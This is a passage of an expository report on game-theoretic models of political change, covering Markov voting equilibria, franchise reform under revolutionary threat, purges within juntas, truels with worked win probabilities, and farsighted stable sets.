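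An environment specifies everyone's payoffs and power in every state. At the start of each period, a shock may replace the current environment with another, and everyone knows the probabilities. People then choose the next state, and finally they receive their payoffs.

A Markov voting equilibrium is a rule that names the next state for each present state and environment. The rule must meet two conditions. A change takes place if some group has the power to make it and all its members do better along the path that follows. And behaviour depends only on the present state and environment, whatever route led there. What counts as "better" is a member's whole stream of payoffs:

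V(s) = u(s) + β × (expected V of the state that comes next, after any shock).

The formal definition splits the first condition into three checks. The next state must be reachable, no group with the power to act may prefer another reachable state to it, and some group with that power must like the move at least as much as staying put. In the equilibrium for the table above, at β = 0.9, an autocracy stays an autocracy, and a limited franchise becomes a democracy, which then stays a democracy. At β = 0.3, the only difference is that an autocracy becomes a limited franchise.

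Acemoglu and colleagues prove that such a rule always exists under their assumptions. Between shocks, society moves in only one direction until it settles, so a reversal requires a shock. Where it finally settles depends on when the shocks arrive.

Apart from exact ties, the rule is unique if every state has just one median player. It can also be unique when only small steps are possible and each player's payoffs rise to a single peak and then fall, as long as shocks don't move the peaks or the balance of power too much. Otherwise there may be several rules. In one example, two people can make changes only by agreement, and three arrangements give one of them payoffs of 20, 5 and 10 and the other 10, 5 and 20. Both want to leave the middle arrangement. At β = 0.9, leaving in either direction is an equilibrium, and which one they follow depends only on their shared expectation.

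### What an expected shock does today

The proof also gives a way to compute the effect of a possible future shock. One first solves the last environment, after which no more shocks can occur, and then works backwards. In each earlier environment, people behave as if there were no shocks, except that β is multiplied by the chance that nothing changes, and each state's payoff includes the expected value of what a shock would bring. People therefore give less weight to the future under the present arrangement, and they find a state more or less attractive depending on where a shock would leave them.

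Suppose that the autocrat faces a revolution with probability q each period, that a revolution would leave him with nothing, and that granting the franchise removes this risk. At β = 0.9, reform is worth 6 + 9 = 15 to him, even though it ends in democracy. Keeping power is worth 4/(1 − 0.9(1 − q)), which falls below 15 once q exceeds about 18.5%. Egorov and Sonin describe the real counterpart, in which a dictator voluntarily gives up power under threat of a revolution that never takes place.

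The effect of a shock also depends on when it arrives. Suppose a society has settled in some state, and a shock then changes payoffs or power only in states to the right of it. The society will either stay or move right, because people had already turned down every move to the left and nothing has changed there. If the shock comes before society reaches that state, society may never reach it. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that this could explain why some democracies last. An early threat can prevent a sufficiently democratic constitution from emerging, but the same threat does not undo one that is already in place and may even lead to further democratic reforms.

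### Extremists and repression

The autocrat's fear of a limited franchise depends on what the middle class would do with it. Suppose extremists can seize power in a full democracy, with probability q per period, but not under a limited franchise. If they do, the middle class gets nothing. At β = 0.9, a middle class that already has the limited franchise gets 4/(1 − 0.9) by keeping it and 5/(1 − 0.9(1 − q)) by moving to full democracy. It keeps the limited franchise if q is above 2.8%. The limited franchise is then stable, so the autocrat grants it and gets 6 in every period. A stronger extremist threat makes him more willing to share power with moderates.

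Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate the same paradox with the Russian tsar, the moderates and the Bolsheviks. The stronger the Bolsheviks are, the less the tsar has to fear that the moderates will join them against him. They call his original fear a "slippery slope", in which a group passes up a state all its members prefer because moving there would give others the power to go further.

In the full model, several groups stand in a line from left to right, and each prefers a different policy. States of the model differ in which groups at one end of the line have lost their political rights, and the median person among those who still have rights sets policy. Everyone loses something from repression. The radicals, at the far left, are a smaller group than their neighbors, so they can impose their policy only by repressing everyone else. A shock can give them the opportunity to do this, and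 such a shock is less likely the more repressed the left already is.

Without radicals, full democracy is stable because the median group gets its preferred policy without the cost of repression. A right-wing regime can also last if repression costs little enough, but repression never rises above its starting level. If radicals may seize power, moderates can have a reason to start repressing the left. Given the chance, radicals are more likely to shut out all other groups when their views are more extreme. They are also more likely to do so when they control events in fewer states, because they then have less chance of influencing later decisions any other way.

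Repression by one side also encourages repression by the other. If it becomes easier for radicals to repress the right, and radicals can take power only while they have political rights, the current rulers repress radicals more now. Acemoglu and colleagues infer that small differences in how hard it is to repress opponents could explain why Russia repressed first its left and then its right while Britain did much less of either, without appealing to a Russian culture of repression. This is possible, but they don't test it. They use the Russian case to motivate the model and don't measure how hard repression was for any group.

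### Reforms that create their own defenders

A reform may also be an experiment that the reformers can't undo. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of early privatisation in the post-communist countries, which created owners powerful enough to block later changes. In their second application, the current decision-makers can try an arrangement of unknown quality. If they do, they learn its quality, but with probability μ another group takes control and keeps the arrangement even if it is bad. If they wait, they have a chance λ per period of learning its quality anyway, for instance from another country.

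The decision turns on the ratio Y of the expected gain per period, if the arrangement is good, to the expected loss per period, if it is bad. The decision-makers experiment if

Y > (1 − β + βλ)(1 − β + βμ)/(1 − β).

With β = 0.9 and λ = 0.1, the ratio must exceed 0.19 if they are sure to keep control and 1.9, ten times as much, if they are sure to lose it (own arithmetic).

However, a worse possible failure can make decision-makers more willing to experiment. If the bad outcome is only moderately bad, the new group would keep the arrangement, so the old decision-makers prefer to wait. If it is disastrous, the new group would also want to reverse it, so losing control no longer matters much. Patient decision-makers therefore experiment when the possible loss is small or very large, but not when it is in between.

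### A member whose power may grow

Suppose that in the trio of A (3), B (4) and C (5), C has a probability p in each period of becoming strong enough to rule alone, for instance by gaining control of the air force. If he does, he removes the others. As before, if A joins B in purging C, A gets 3/7 of the resource for one period, and then B removes him. All figures here are this report's own calculations and assume no cost of change.

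If A stays loyal to the trio, C's possible takeover has the same effect on him as a possible fall of the regime, so he weighs the future by β(1 − p) instead of β. He therefore backs the purge if

β(1 − p) < 5/12.

At β = 0.9, A joins the purge only if p is above about 0.54. So he tolerates an even chance that C will become dictator next period, because the purge would certainly leave him under a dictator.

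A's tolerance depends on how quickly B would turn on him. If B has only a 25% chance per period of purging him, then at β = 0.9 a 10% chance per period that C takes over is enough for A to prefer B. A has to choose between two possible dictators, and when B needs several years to organise the second purge, even a modest threat from C can make B the better choice.

If C's prospects of growing stronger are too good, A and B remove him before he gains anything, so he would be better off if he could credibly give up those prospects. He can also pay for A's loyalty. At p = 0.6, A would normally join the purge, but he stays if C raises his share from 25% to about 27.5%. This costs C little because A's alternative is so poor. C can pay A each period, and he has a reason to keep paying as long as B is looking for a partner.

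B can also bid for A's support, since he expects to rule alone from the next period on. If he gives A the entire resource for one period, A joins him when p is above 1/6, instead of 0.54. C can still outbid B by giving A part of his own 42%, but only while p is below about 0.63. The basic model rules out this bidding by fixing the shares, so it probably overstates how stable a group of three real officers would be if one of them were about to gain control of the air force.

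Besides purges, an expected loss of power can lead people to choose inefficient policies or civil war now, as in several earlier models that Acemoglu and colleagues relate to their own work.

### What a left-to-right order leaves out

The calculation for A, B and C uses the backward reasoning of the 2015 paper, but the paper's theorems don't cover it. They require that players and states can be ordered so that later players always gain more from a move to a later state, and no such ordering exists even for the three possible pairs. If the players are ordered A, B, C, for example, B's share minus A's is −37.5 percentage points in the pair of A and C, +14 in the pair of A and B, and +44 in the pair of B and C, so the pairs would have to go in that order. But C's share minus B's rises in a different order: A and B, then B and C, then A and C. The other orders of the players fail in the same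 way (own arithmetic).

This is a serious gap for anyone applying the 2015 results to a junta. The order makes sense for a conflict over policy, where a general who dislikes land reform will dislike a larger one even more, but it makes little sense for a struggle over membership, since the members of a junta may agree on every policy and still want to remove one another.

The assumption about power also excludes some political conflicts. Under it, right-wing players can lose influence only when the state moves left. It doesn't fit a liberal elite that extends the vote and thereby puts religious conservatives in charge, because a move in one direction gives power to people at the other end. Acemoglu and colleagues describe conflicts over more than one dimension as a harder problem that remains to be solved.

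As in the elimination game, people respond only to the present situation, not to how it came about. Egorov and Sonin consider this assumption especially weak for dictatorships, where rulers hold office for life and a deposed ruler may return by force.

### Voting rules that can replace themselves

Other work drops the left-to-right order. Gafni (2025), in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, asks which voting rules survive if people can use a rule to vote on replacing it. He is mainly interested in whether decentralised autonomous organisations, groups that make decisions through voting software on a blockchain, drift towards rule by a few. Each voter compares rules by how often he expects the group's decisions in future votes to match his own view. A rule is self-maintaining if no other rule can beat it in a vote held under the existing rule.

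Majority rule does badly here. If A, B and C have one vote each and every opinion is a fair coin toss, each of them gets their way 75% of the time. If decisions instead need the consent of both A and B and ignore C, A and B still get their way 75% of the time, but C drops to 50% (own arithmetic). A and B are indifferent between the two rules, so if indifferent voters may support a change, their two votes are enough to exclude C.

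In this case, with coin-toss opinions and no allowance for loyalty to the existing rule, Gafni proves that only a dictatorship is self-maintaining among all rules in which more support never hurts a proposal and unanimous votes prevail. Some other rules also last if indifferent voters keep the existing rule and the rule must survive any shared beliefs. Among rules with weighted votes, the ones that last are exactly those whose minimal winning coalitions (groups that can pass a motion but couldn't if any one member left) have at most two members. Both results are discouraging for anyone who hopes that a formal constitution will keep power dispersed.

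Gafni considers voters who look only one step ahead and, as an extension, voters who look further. A group that looks further may like a new rule but vote against it because it would later lead to one the group dislikes. If every group able to change the existing rule has such a reason, that rule lasts even though people would like other rules better. The autocrat's reasoning is the same, but here it protects whatever rule is in place, including majority rule.

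In the three-person example, this kind of foresight doesn't save C. Once decisions need the consent of both A and B, each can block any further change, so neither has to fear losing his say next. Acemoglu and colleagues show that if a monarch keeps a veto under a constitutional monarchy, the power that the poor could gain there doesn't affect his decision to move to it. Likewise, the autocrat in the table would reform at any level of patience if he had a veto over the second step.

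## When elimination is a matter of chance: three-way fights

In every purge described so far, the side with more power is certain to win, as B is once he is alone with A. Real attacks often fail, for example because a bomb goes off late or a key officer loses his nerve. A truel allows for such failures, since its three players shoot at one another and may miss. Each player has a hit rate, the probability that his shot removes the person he aims at, and everybody knows all three rates. In the usual version, players fire one at a time until only one remains, and he wins. Players can shoot without a vote or a partner's consent.

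### From puzzle books to game theory

Phillips printed a version of the three-way duel problem in 1937, and Kinnaird printed another in 1946. As Ferguson explains in *Choice of Weapons for the Truel*, Kinnaird's players draw lots once for the order of firing and keep to it. Larson restated the puzzle in 1948 as a dart game. In Moser's solution, the worst shot fires into the ground until one of the other two is gone.

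The economist Martin Shubik turned the puzzle into a question about society in his 1954 essay "Does the Fittest Necessarily Survive?". His players draw lots before every shot to decide who fires. If the three hit 80%, 60% and 40% of the time, their chances of winning are 29.6%, 33.3% and 37.0%, so the best shot does worst. The other two both aim at him because neither wants to face him in the final duel.

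Shubik also coined the name "truel". The mathematician D. Marc Kilgour then worked out the equilibria, meaning the choices of target where no player gains by being the only one to switch. He published papers on simultaneous fire in 1972 and on firing in turn in 1975 and 1978. In 1997 he and the political scientist Steven Brams surveyed the subject in "The Truel".

### One case in full

Suppose three shooters, A, B and C, fire in that order repeatedly. A hits one time in three, B two times in three and C every time, and anyone may miss on purpose. *Quantum two and three person duels* uses the same hit rates for its three shooters before adding quantum rules.

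As with purges, one starts from the end, which here is a duel. If the player who fires first has hit rate x and his opponent has y, the first wins with probability

f = x + (1 − x)(1 − y) f, so f = x / (x + y − xy).

When A fires first against B, he wins either by hitting at once or, if both miss, by winning when the duel starts again. So he wins 3/7 of these duels, but only 1/7 if B fires first. Against C, he wins a third of the time if he fires first and never if he fires second.

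If all three are alive at C's turn, he removes B, because he then faces one shot from A, which he survives two times in three. If he removed A instead, he would face B's shot and survive only one time in three. B can foresee that C will remove him, so his only hope is to hit C first.

A therefore knows that B and C will fight each other if he stays out of it. If he misses on purpose, B hits C with probability 2/3, and A then has the first shot against B. Otherwise C removes B, and A has one shot at C. His chance of winning is

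2/3 × 3/7 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 25/63.

B wins by hitting C and then surviving the duel with A, which has probability 2/3 × 4/7 = 24/63. C wins only if both B and A miss, which has probability 1/3 × 2/3 = 14/63. The table compares this with what happens if A tries to hit someone. These figures, and all later ones without a named source, are my own calculations.

| A's first shot | A wins | B wins | C wins |
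|---|---|---|---|
| Misses on purpose | 25/63 (39.7%) | 24/63 (38.1%) | 14/63 (22.2%) |
| Aims at C | 59/189 (31.2%) | 102/189 (54.0%) | 28/189 (14.8%) |
| Aims at B | 50/189 (26.5%) | 48/189 (25.4%) | 91/189 (48.1%) |

Hitting either opponent does A no good because the survivor shoots next. If A removes C, B fires first and A wins one duel in seven. If A removes B, C kills him at once. If A waits, someone else removes one of his opponents and A gets the first shot afterwards. Donald Knuth made a related point, cited in *On the Nash Equilibria of a Simple Discounted Duel* (2023), that a player who passes gives his opponent no reason, as far as survival goes, to shoot back.

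Ferguson treats firing into the ground as always right for the worst shot in a fixed order. Kilgour's result is more careful. Toral and Amengual restate it in *Distribution of winners in truel games* for players who fire in order from worst to best. If C is a perfect shot, the condition reduces to a simple one: A should aim at C only when

b < (1 − a)(1 − b)²,

where a and b are the hit rates of A and B. This never holds once b is above about 38%. But if A hits 10% of the time and B 20%, A wins 16.5% by aiming at C and 15.1% by waiting. B is then so unlikely to deal with C that A has to help. (Toral and Amengual print the winning chances for these two cases under each other's conditions, so anyone using their formulas has to swap them.)

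### The same three under other rules

The ranking of 25, 24 and 14 depends heavily on the rules. The next table keeps the hit rates at 1/3, 2/3 and 1 and changes one thing at a time.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order A, B, C; players may pass | 39.7% | 38.1% | 22.2% |
| Order A, C, B; players may pass | 33.3% | 0 | 66.7% |
| Order A, B, C; everyone must fire at someone | 31.2% | 54.0% | 14.8% |
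| New draw before each shot | 29.2% | 33.3% | 37.5% |
| All fire at once, each at his strongest rival | 77.8% | 0 | 14.8% |
| One bullet each, order A, B, C; survivors split the prize | 44.4% | 38.9% | 16.7% |

In the second row, C fires before B, removes him and then has to survive only one shot from A. A should still pass, but he can't benefit from a fight between B and C if B never gets to fire.

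If nobody may pass, the middle player gains most, because A now has to help him fire at the strongest player. Mastrakoulis and Kehagias (2024), in *Static Nuel Games with Terminal Payoff*, prove that under this rule each of three players with different hit rates should always aim at his stronger opponent. The best shot's chance of winning still depends on the hit rates and on who fires first. With rates of 50%, 70% and 95%, he wins only 7% of the time if the worst shot goes first, 14% if the middle player does and 47% if he goes first himself. With rates of 10%, 20% and 90%, he wins between 62% and 86% of the time, because the other two are so likely to miss. Having to shoot can even be fatal, since if all three are perfect shots, whoever fires first kills one opponent and is then killed by the other.

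When the players draw lots before each shot, A, the weakest, loses his advantage, and the better shots are more likely to win. Hitting someone no longer guarantees an opponent the next shot, so A gains nothing by waiting and aims at C. By Toral and Amengual's formula, the worst shot beats the best under this rule only if his hit rate is more than about 41% of the best one's. Shubik's weakest player is above that threshold, at half, while A is below it, at a third.

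Simultaneous fire helps A most. C kills B in the first volley, while A and B together have a seven-in-nine chance of hitting C, which would leave A alone. If C survives, he kills A in the next volley, but A sometimes kills him too, so 7.4% of all fights end with no survivors. A has no reason to pass, since he can't lose his turn. But A's 78% chance of winning depends on B aiming at C, and B has no reason to prefer that target because he dies in the first volley whatever he does.

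Hare and Kaleem (2019) found that a truel in which players fire in turn (sequential) approaches one in which they fire together (simultaneous) as all three hit rates approach zero. That makes sense, because going first is worth little when almost every shot misses.

When ammunition is limited, players have an added reason to fear someone who hasn't fired. With one bullet each, A should keep his. If B then misses C, C shoots A, because A's gun is still loaded and B's is empty. A still does better this way than by firing into the air, which would give him 41.7% of the prize. With unlimited bullets, holding fire and firing into the air are equivalent.

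#### Known and unknown last rounds

If everyone knows which shot is the last, the player who fires it need not fear retaliation. Bossert, Brams and Kilgour (2000), in *Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Truels*, study three players who never miss. Each wants first to survive and then to have as few others as possible survive, and each dislikes one opponent more than the other. If they fire once each in a known order, two survive. The first player holds his fire, and the second usually shoots the third before the third can shoot him. If they fire in turn for two or more rounds and know the number of rounds, exactly one survives. When each player dislikes a different opponent, the survivor can depend on whether the number of rounds is odd or even. If they fire simultaneously over several rounds and know the number, everyone dies.

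Uncertainty about when a fight will end can keep anyone from shooting. Suppose three perfect shots fire in turn, survivors split a prize equally, and after each turn the fight goes on with probability q. Whoever shoots first gets half the prize if the fight stops there, and dies if it goes on. Shooting first is therefore worth (1 − q)/2, compared with 1/3 if nobody ever shoots, so everyone can hold fire as long as q is above 1/3. The same threshold came up for impatient members of a trio that splits its benefits equally, where any two will purge the third if β is below 1/3. In both cases, an attacker gets half instead of a third for a while and then loses everything.

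Dorraki, Allison and Abbott (2019), in *Truels and strategies for survival*, mention a moral that others have drawn from this contrast, that people with an open-ended future behave more responsibly because they may later face consequences for what they do today. The calculation supports this only if people can shoot back in the next round and think that round is likely enough to happen.

The figures above apply when players respond only to who is alive and whose turn it is. If players can also respond to earlier shots, other equilibria exist. In some of them, the two better marksmen hold fire and leave the worst to attack someone, and the best marksman can then be the most likely winner.

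### More players and repeated fights

With more than three players, shooting the strongest can be a mistake. Mastrakoulis and Kehagias work out a fight among four players with hit rates of 70%, 100%, 100% and 50%, who fire in that order and cannot pass. The first player should shoot at the weakest. If he removed one of the perfect shooters, the other would fire next and remove him as the stronger of the two remaining opponents. If he removes the weakest, the next perfect shooter removes the other, and the first player then fires first at the survivor. By aiming at the weakest, he wins 66% of the time overall.

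Players can also act like allies without any agreement. With hit rates of 80%, 40%, 85% and 50%, the first player aims at the fourth, the fourth at the second, the second at the third and the third at the first. The first and second players are each shooting at the person who threatens the other, and so are the third and fourth, as if there were two teams. In another example, three weak players with hit rates of 5%, 10% and 15% all aim at a fourth with 70%. He still wins between 49% and 67% of the time, and Mastrakoulis and Kehagias warn that weak players rarely unite like this in their examples.

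A single example can't show how often being a weak shot helps, so Toral and Amengual imagine a competition in which the three hit rates for each truel are drawn at random, with every rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. If the next shooter is also drawn at random before each shot, the best shots still win most often overall. If the players fire in a fixed order from worst to best, the most common hit rate among winners is about 57%. Dorraki and colleagues simulated a million truels for each combination of hit rates, with the worst shot going first and the best one perfect. Passing gives the worst shot the highest chance over a much wider range of combinations than aiming at the strongest does, and choosing a target at random shrinks that range to a narrow strip.

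Players who could choose their own hit rates would not always choose the highest. Ferguson lets three players choose in turn, each knowing the earlier choices, before they play Shubik's version. The first chooses 50%, the second 100% and the third just under 50%, and they win with probabilities of about 1/4, 1/3 and 5/12. The third player's choice resembles that of the contender with power 7.5 who does best by cutting his power to just below 5. But when the players must fire in order from worst shot to best, the third to choose takes 100% and wins most often, 42% of the time.

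Biologists have used fights among many players to explain why weaker types persist in a population. The paradox that weaker players win disappears under more realistic assumptions, for instance if duels occur alongside truels (three-way duels), targets shoot back and fights can end without a winner. Weaker types can still persist under these assumptions. On networks, where players fight their neighbours, the strongest types can also survive more often.

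Recent work moves further from the shooting puzzle. Catepillán and co-authors (2025) study a challenger who faces two incumbents, such as two dominant firms, and must choose whether to fight them together or one at a time. Only the challenger knows his own strength, whereas in an ordinary truel all the players know one another's hit rates. *God numbers for Graphs, Games and Groups* (2026) uses "truel" for a three-player game without chance in which no player can force a win alone but pairs can.

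### Fights and purges

The strongest member has cause to worry in both models, but for different reasons. Under majority rule, three people with powers of 50, 70 and 95 form a lasting trio, just as 3, 4 and 5 do, and the strongest gets a 44% share. If the same numbers are hit rates and everyone has to fire, the strongest wins only 7% of the time when the weakest goes first. The two weaker members can purge him only if both agree, and the weaker of them refuses, whereas in the fight each can shoot without the other's agreement and prefers to have him gone.

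The need for consent protects members of a ruling group much as enforceable promises do elsewhere. Bossert and colleagues compare how three perfect shots fare with and without binding agreements. When shots are simultaneous, at most one player survives without an agreement. An agreement not to shoot can keep all three alive, and no single player or pair can be sure of doing better by breaking away. The trio of 3, 4 and 5 stays together without an agreement, because no member can purge another alone.

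The weakest player, A, is also safe in a purge because the others need his power to outweigh someone, but in a truel he is safe because the other two would rather shoot each other first. In a truel, he loses that protection as soon as one of them is gone. No lasting pair or trio can form, because the fight goes on until one person is left.

A truel is therefore a reasonable model of warlords or gangs with their own gunmen, and of firms or candidates who each decide alone whom to attack. Dorraki and colleagues cite a model of this kind in which firms that care enough about the future concentrate on the strongest rival, so weak firms grow, strong firms shrink and all stay in business. The purge model fits a politburo or cabinet in which an arrest needs colleagues' backing and the side with the votes or troops can be confident of winning.

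Many juntas lie in between. It may take both A and B to remove C, and either of them may then be able to win the fight between them. Suppose that members care only about the final result and that each wins this last fight with a probability proportional to his power. If A joins B against C, he has a 3/7 chance of getting everything, which is worth as much to him on average as an enforceable promise of 3/7 of the resource. He accepts, and so does B. The trio breaks up and the pair that Riker would have predicted forms, but A and B then fight until one of them is gone.

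The trio can survive without certainty about who would win a fight, though. The three stay together if B and C would each beat A more than three times in four, and C would beat B more than two times in three. Even when the odds of winning are proportional to power, the trio lasts if its members think being killed is as bad as ruling alone is good.

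## Checking the answer with farsighted stable sets

In the truel, the order of firing strongly affected who won. Acemoglu and colleagues also derive the ruling coalition from a game with set rules about who proposes and who votes, so their answer might depend partly on those rules. Cooperative game theory offers a way to check, because it leaves out proposals and votes. It uses only a list of possible outcomes and the groups that can change one into another. An outcome lasts if no group that can change it has a good reason to, and most of the dispute is over what counts as a good reason.

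### Domination, the core and the stable set

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out the idea of dominance in 1944. One outcome dominates another if some group can bring it about and every member of that group prefers it. The core is the set of outcomes that no other outcome dominates.

For a ruling group, the outcomes are the coalitions that might hold power, and coalition Y dominates coalition X if Y is a winning subcoalition of X. The members of Y can then remove the rest of X, and every member of Y gains.

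The core isn't much use here because, like Tullock's junta, it doesn't account for the next purge. Under majority rule without ties, every group of two or more can drop its weakest member, so the core contains only lone rulers and excludes the trio of A (3), B (4) and C (5).

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's own solution, the stable set, is less strict than the core. No outcome in a stable set dominates another outcome in it (internal stability), and for every outcome outside the set, some outcome inside dominates it (external stability). A stable outcome can therefore be dominated, but only by an outcome outside the set. Ray and Vohra (2013), in *The Farsighted Stable Set*, point out that this makes the definition circular. Stability is a property of a whole set, so one can't test a single outcome for it, as one can for membership of the core.

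### Why the self-enforcing coalitions are the only stable set

A coalition is self-enforcing exactly when no self-enforcing coalition dominates it. The set of self-enforcing coalitions is therefore internally stable, because none of them dominates another, and externally stable, because every coalition outside the set is dominated by at least one of them. This proof is the report's own, as is every later proof and figure here without a named source.

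No other stable set exists. Nothing dominates a lone ruler, so every stable set must include every lone ruler. Because purges only make coalitions smaller, whether a larger coalition belongs depends only on which smaller ones do. The lone rulers therefore determine which pairs belong, the lone rulers and pairs determine which trios belong, and so on up to the whole group.

Four members with powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10 can form fifteen coalitions, five of which are stable under majority rule.

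| Coalition | What dominates it | In the stable set? |
|---|---|---|
| Any member alone | Nothing | Yes |
| Any pair | Its stronger member | No |
| 3, 4 and 5 | Only pairs, which are not stable | Yes |
| Any trio with 10 | 10 alone | No |
| All four | 3, 4 and 5 together, among others | No |

The only stable coalition that dominates the coalition of all four members is the trio of 3, 4 and 5, so the trio purges the member with 10. The rule for the ultimate ruling coalition gives the same result.

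Without the shrinking, a stable set may not exist. Ray and Vohra give the example of three people who can share a room in pairs. The first would rather live with the second than with the third, the second prefers the third to the first, the third prefers the first to the second, and all of them prefer any roommate to none. Whichever pair forms, one of its members and the person left out would rather live together. The three pairs therefore dominate one another in a circle, so no set of them meets both conditions.

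A stable set identifies which coalitions can last, but it doesn't always determine which one will form. If the fourth member has 4.5 instead of 10, all four trios are stable, and each can purge the remaining member. Only the rule that the lightest trio prevails singles out 3, 4 and 4.5.

That extra rule is unnecessary if the survivors can bring back people they removed earlier. A coalition then dominates another if it has less total power and the members they share have more power than the rest of the old coalition. The trio with powers 3, 4 and 4.5 dominates the trio with 3, 4 and 5, because the members with 3 and 4 can replace the member with 5 with the one with 4.5. It also dominates the other two trios, so it's the only stable one. Coalitions can now gain members, but each move still lowers their total power, so moves can't lead back to an earlier coalition, and the stable set is again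 unique.

The stable states in the 2012 model of constitutions and clubs also form a stable set, and a similar result can hold in bargaining over policies. In *Dynamic Bargaining and External Stability with Veto Players*, Anesi and Duggan (2015) study patient players who bargain repeatedly under an oligarchical voting rule, where at least one player with a veto sometimes gets to propose. They prove that a set of alternatives can be the set of outcomes where bargaining settles if and only if it is a von Neumann-Morgenstern stable set.

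### Looking past the next move

In 1974 the economist John Harsanyi objected to the reasoning behind stable sets. Suppose a group could replace x with y, but y would then give way to z. By that reasoning, the group has no reason to move because the gain from y won't last. Harsanyi argued that this depends on whether the group prefers z to x. If it does, it may move to y just to reach z, even if it hates y.

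The gift of guns in the group with powers of 2, 3, 6 and 10 works this way. It lets 6 join 2 and 3 in removing 10, which is his aim. Judged by the next step alone, the gift is a mistake, because it cuts his share from 29% to 24%.

Harsanyi therefore proposed farsighted domination, in which z may dominate x through a chain of moves. Each group in the chain must have the power to make its move, and all its members must prefer the end of the chain to the outcome they are leaving, whatever they get in between. Replacing ordinary domination with farsighted domination in the definition of a stable set gives a farsighted stable set.

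A chain of moves is a threat only if the coalition it ends in lasts. In the example, the new trio lasts only if guns can change hands no more than once. Its members have powers of 2.5, 3.5 and 5. If the member with 3.5 could pass another half unit to the member with 2.5, they would have 3 each, and could then remove the member with 5 and rule as an exactly balanced pair.

When people can't trade guns, foresight doesn't change which coalitions last. Suppose a chain of purges leads from X to Z. The first group to move has more than the threshold share of X's power, and all its members prefer Z to X. Since purged members get nothing, they must all be in Z. So Z also has more than the threshold share and could have removed everyone else in one move. Any chain of purges that someone would want to start could therefore be done in one step, and the farsighted stable set consists of the same self-enforcing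 coalitions.

So in general, foresight matters only if the group that starts the chain can't move directly to the final outcome. For example, 6 needs two colleagues who feel safe with him before the purge can begin.

People may also look only a few steps ahead. In *Limited Farsightedness in Priority-Based Matching* (2022), people compare their present situation with the one *k* steps later, which is the same as full foresight once *k* is large enough. In the trio of 3, 4 and 5, members who look one step ahead purge each other down to a single ruler, but with two steps A refuses. Looking two steps ahead is enough for groups of any size if the second purge goes straight to a coalition that lasts, because that coalition leaves out at least one of the first purgers. But to know which coalitions last, the members still have to work through all the smaller ones.

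### Optimists and pessimists

Farsighted domination also has a weakness. Suppose a colonel can hand his regiment to a younger officer, who can then either take him into the cabinet or pension him off. The colonel values his present position at 2, a cabinet seat at 3, a pension at 1 and being left with nothing at 0. The officer prefers either choice to making no decision.

The cabinet seat farsightedly dominates the colonel's present position because he and the officer both gain from the whole chain. Under the farsighted stable set, the colonel therefore won't keep his regiment. This holds even if the officer would much rather pension him off, because the definition requires only that the officer gain by acting, not that he choose what he likes best.

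Chwe (1994), in *Farsighted Coalitional Stability*, was more cautious. A set of outcomes is consistent if it contains exactly those outcomes that every group is deterred from leaving. A group is deterred if its move might end, at once or after further farsighted moves, at an outcome in the set that leaves at least one of its members no better off. The largest such set is the largest consistent set. The colonel's present position belongs to it because he might end up with a pension, and it would still belong if the officer were eager to have him in the cabinet.

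Neither concept accounts for which of his two options the officer prefers, though backward induction would settle this in one line of argument. The farsighted stable set is too optimistic about what others will do, and the largest consistent set is too pessimistic. According to a note in *Coalition Formation among Farsighted Agents*, the economist Licun Xue later proposed optimistic and conservative versions of a single approach, in which people consider only the final outcomes that might follow from their choices.

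Chwe's cautious approach rarely leaves us without an answer. Béal, Durieu and Solal (2007), in *Farsighted Coalitional Stability in TU-games*, prove that the largest consistent set is never empty in games where each group has a total it can divide as it likes. The set can be large, though, because one possible disappointing result is enough to deter a group from moving away from an outcome.

The optimistic and pessimistic views agree about purges. If a winning group moves to a self-enforcing coalition, no further purge follows. If it moves to any other coalition, some self-enforcing coalition comes next. When the starting coalition is self-enforcing, every possible successor leaves out at least one of the purgers, because a successor that included them all could have carried out the purge by itself. So even an optimist expects at least one purger to be left out. Acemoglu and colleagues also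 find that the largest consistent set matches the stable states in their 2012 model.

The agreement depends on members sharing one expectation about what comes next. Consider five members with powers of 3, 4, 4.5, 5 and 11. The group of all five is self-enforcing. The four weaker members could remove the strongest, but any three of them could then purge the fourth. Under the rule of the lightest coalition, the member with power 5 would be purged, so he refuses to take part, and the other three are too weak to act without him. If the four don't know this rule, each may hope that someone else will be purged next, and then they all join in removing the strongest. Both farsighted concepts exclude this because everyone in a group has to judge the same final outcome.

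Chwe also assumes that coalitions act publicly and can't make binding contracts. The assumption about contracts fits a junta very well, but the one about public action fits less well, since a plot usually fails once its target hears about it.

### Power over those outside the group

Ray and Vohra also object that Harsanyi's definition lets a group that moves decide what everyone outside the group gets. This makes no difference in ordinary domination, where only the members' payoffs count, but it matters in a chain of moves, because outsiders' payoffs determine who moves next.

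Suppose three business partners earn 12 together, any two earn 6 without the third, and one alone earns nothing. If they split the 12 equally, each gets 4, and no pair gains by leaving because it would give up 8 to earn 6. This split is well inside the core, but it can't belong to a farsighted stable set as Harsanyi defines it, because some group would have to make the last move to it. A pair can't make that move because it can't earn 8. The three together won't make it because under his definition the full 12 is always divided, so they can't all gain.

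A split of 3, 3 and 6 does form such a set by itself, but for a strange reason. If the first partner has less than 3, he can walk out with nothing and assign all 12 to the third, although the third can't earn anything alone. The first two, both now at zero, then form a pair with 3 each and leave the third with 6. A theorem of Béal and colleagues, reproduced by Ray and Vohra, shows that each of Harsanyi's stable sets in games like this is a single division that gives some smaller group no more than it could earn on its own, so none contains a division from the interior of the core.

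Ray and Vohra require what they call coalitional sovereignty, meaning that a group that moves chooses how to divide its own earnings, and the groups it leaves untouched stay together and keep what they had. Under this rule, the equal split dominates every other state. For example, if the partners divide the 12 as 8, 3 and 1, the one with 3 leaves. The remaining pair earns only 6, so one of them gets 3 or less and leaves too. All three then have zero and agree on 4 each. Everyone who moved ends up with more than he had when he moved.

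Their main theorem shows when a single division forms a farsighted stable set by itself. The division must be efficient, and whenever some separate groups could each secure their members' shares without outside help, some group among the remaining people must be able to do so too. Every division in the interior of the core meets this condition, and every division that meets it is in the core. Although the core is defined by looking only one step ahead, almost all of its divisions also pass this farsighted test.

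The theorem also covers a ten-player game that William Lucas constructed in 1968. The game has no stable set in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, so such a set doesn't always exist. Ray and Vohra find a farsighted stable set for it, in which the players form five pairs and each pair divides 1, with 0.9 going to one player and 0.1 to the other. In their 2013 paper, they still only conjectured that every game with freely divisible totals has a farsighted stable set.

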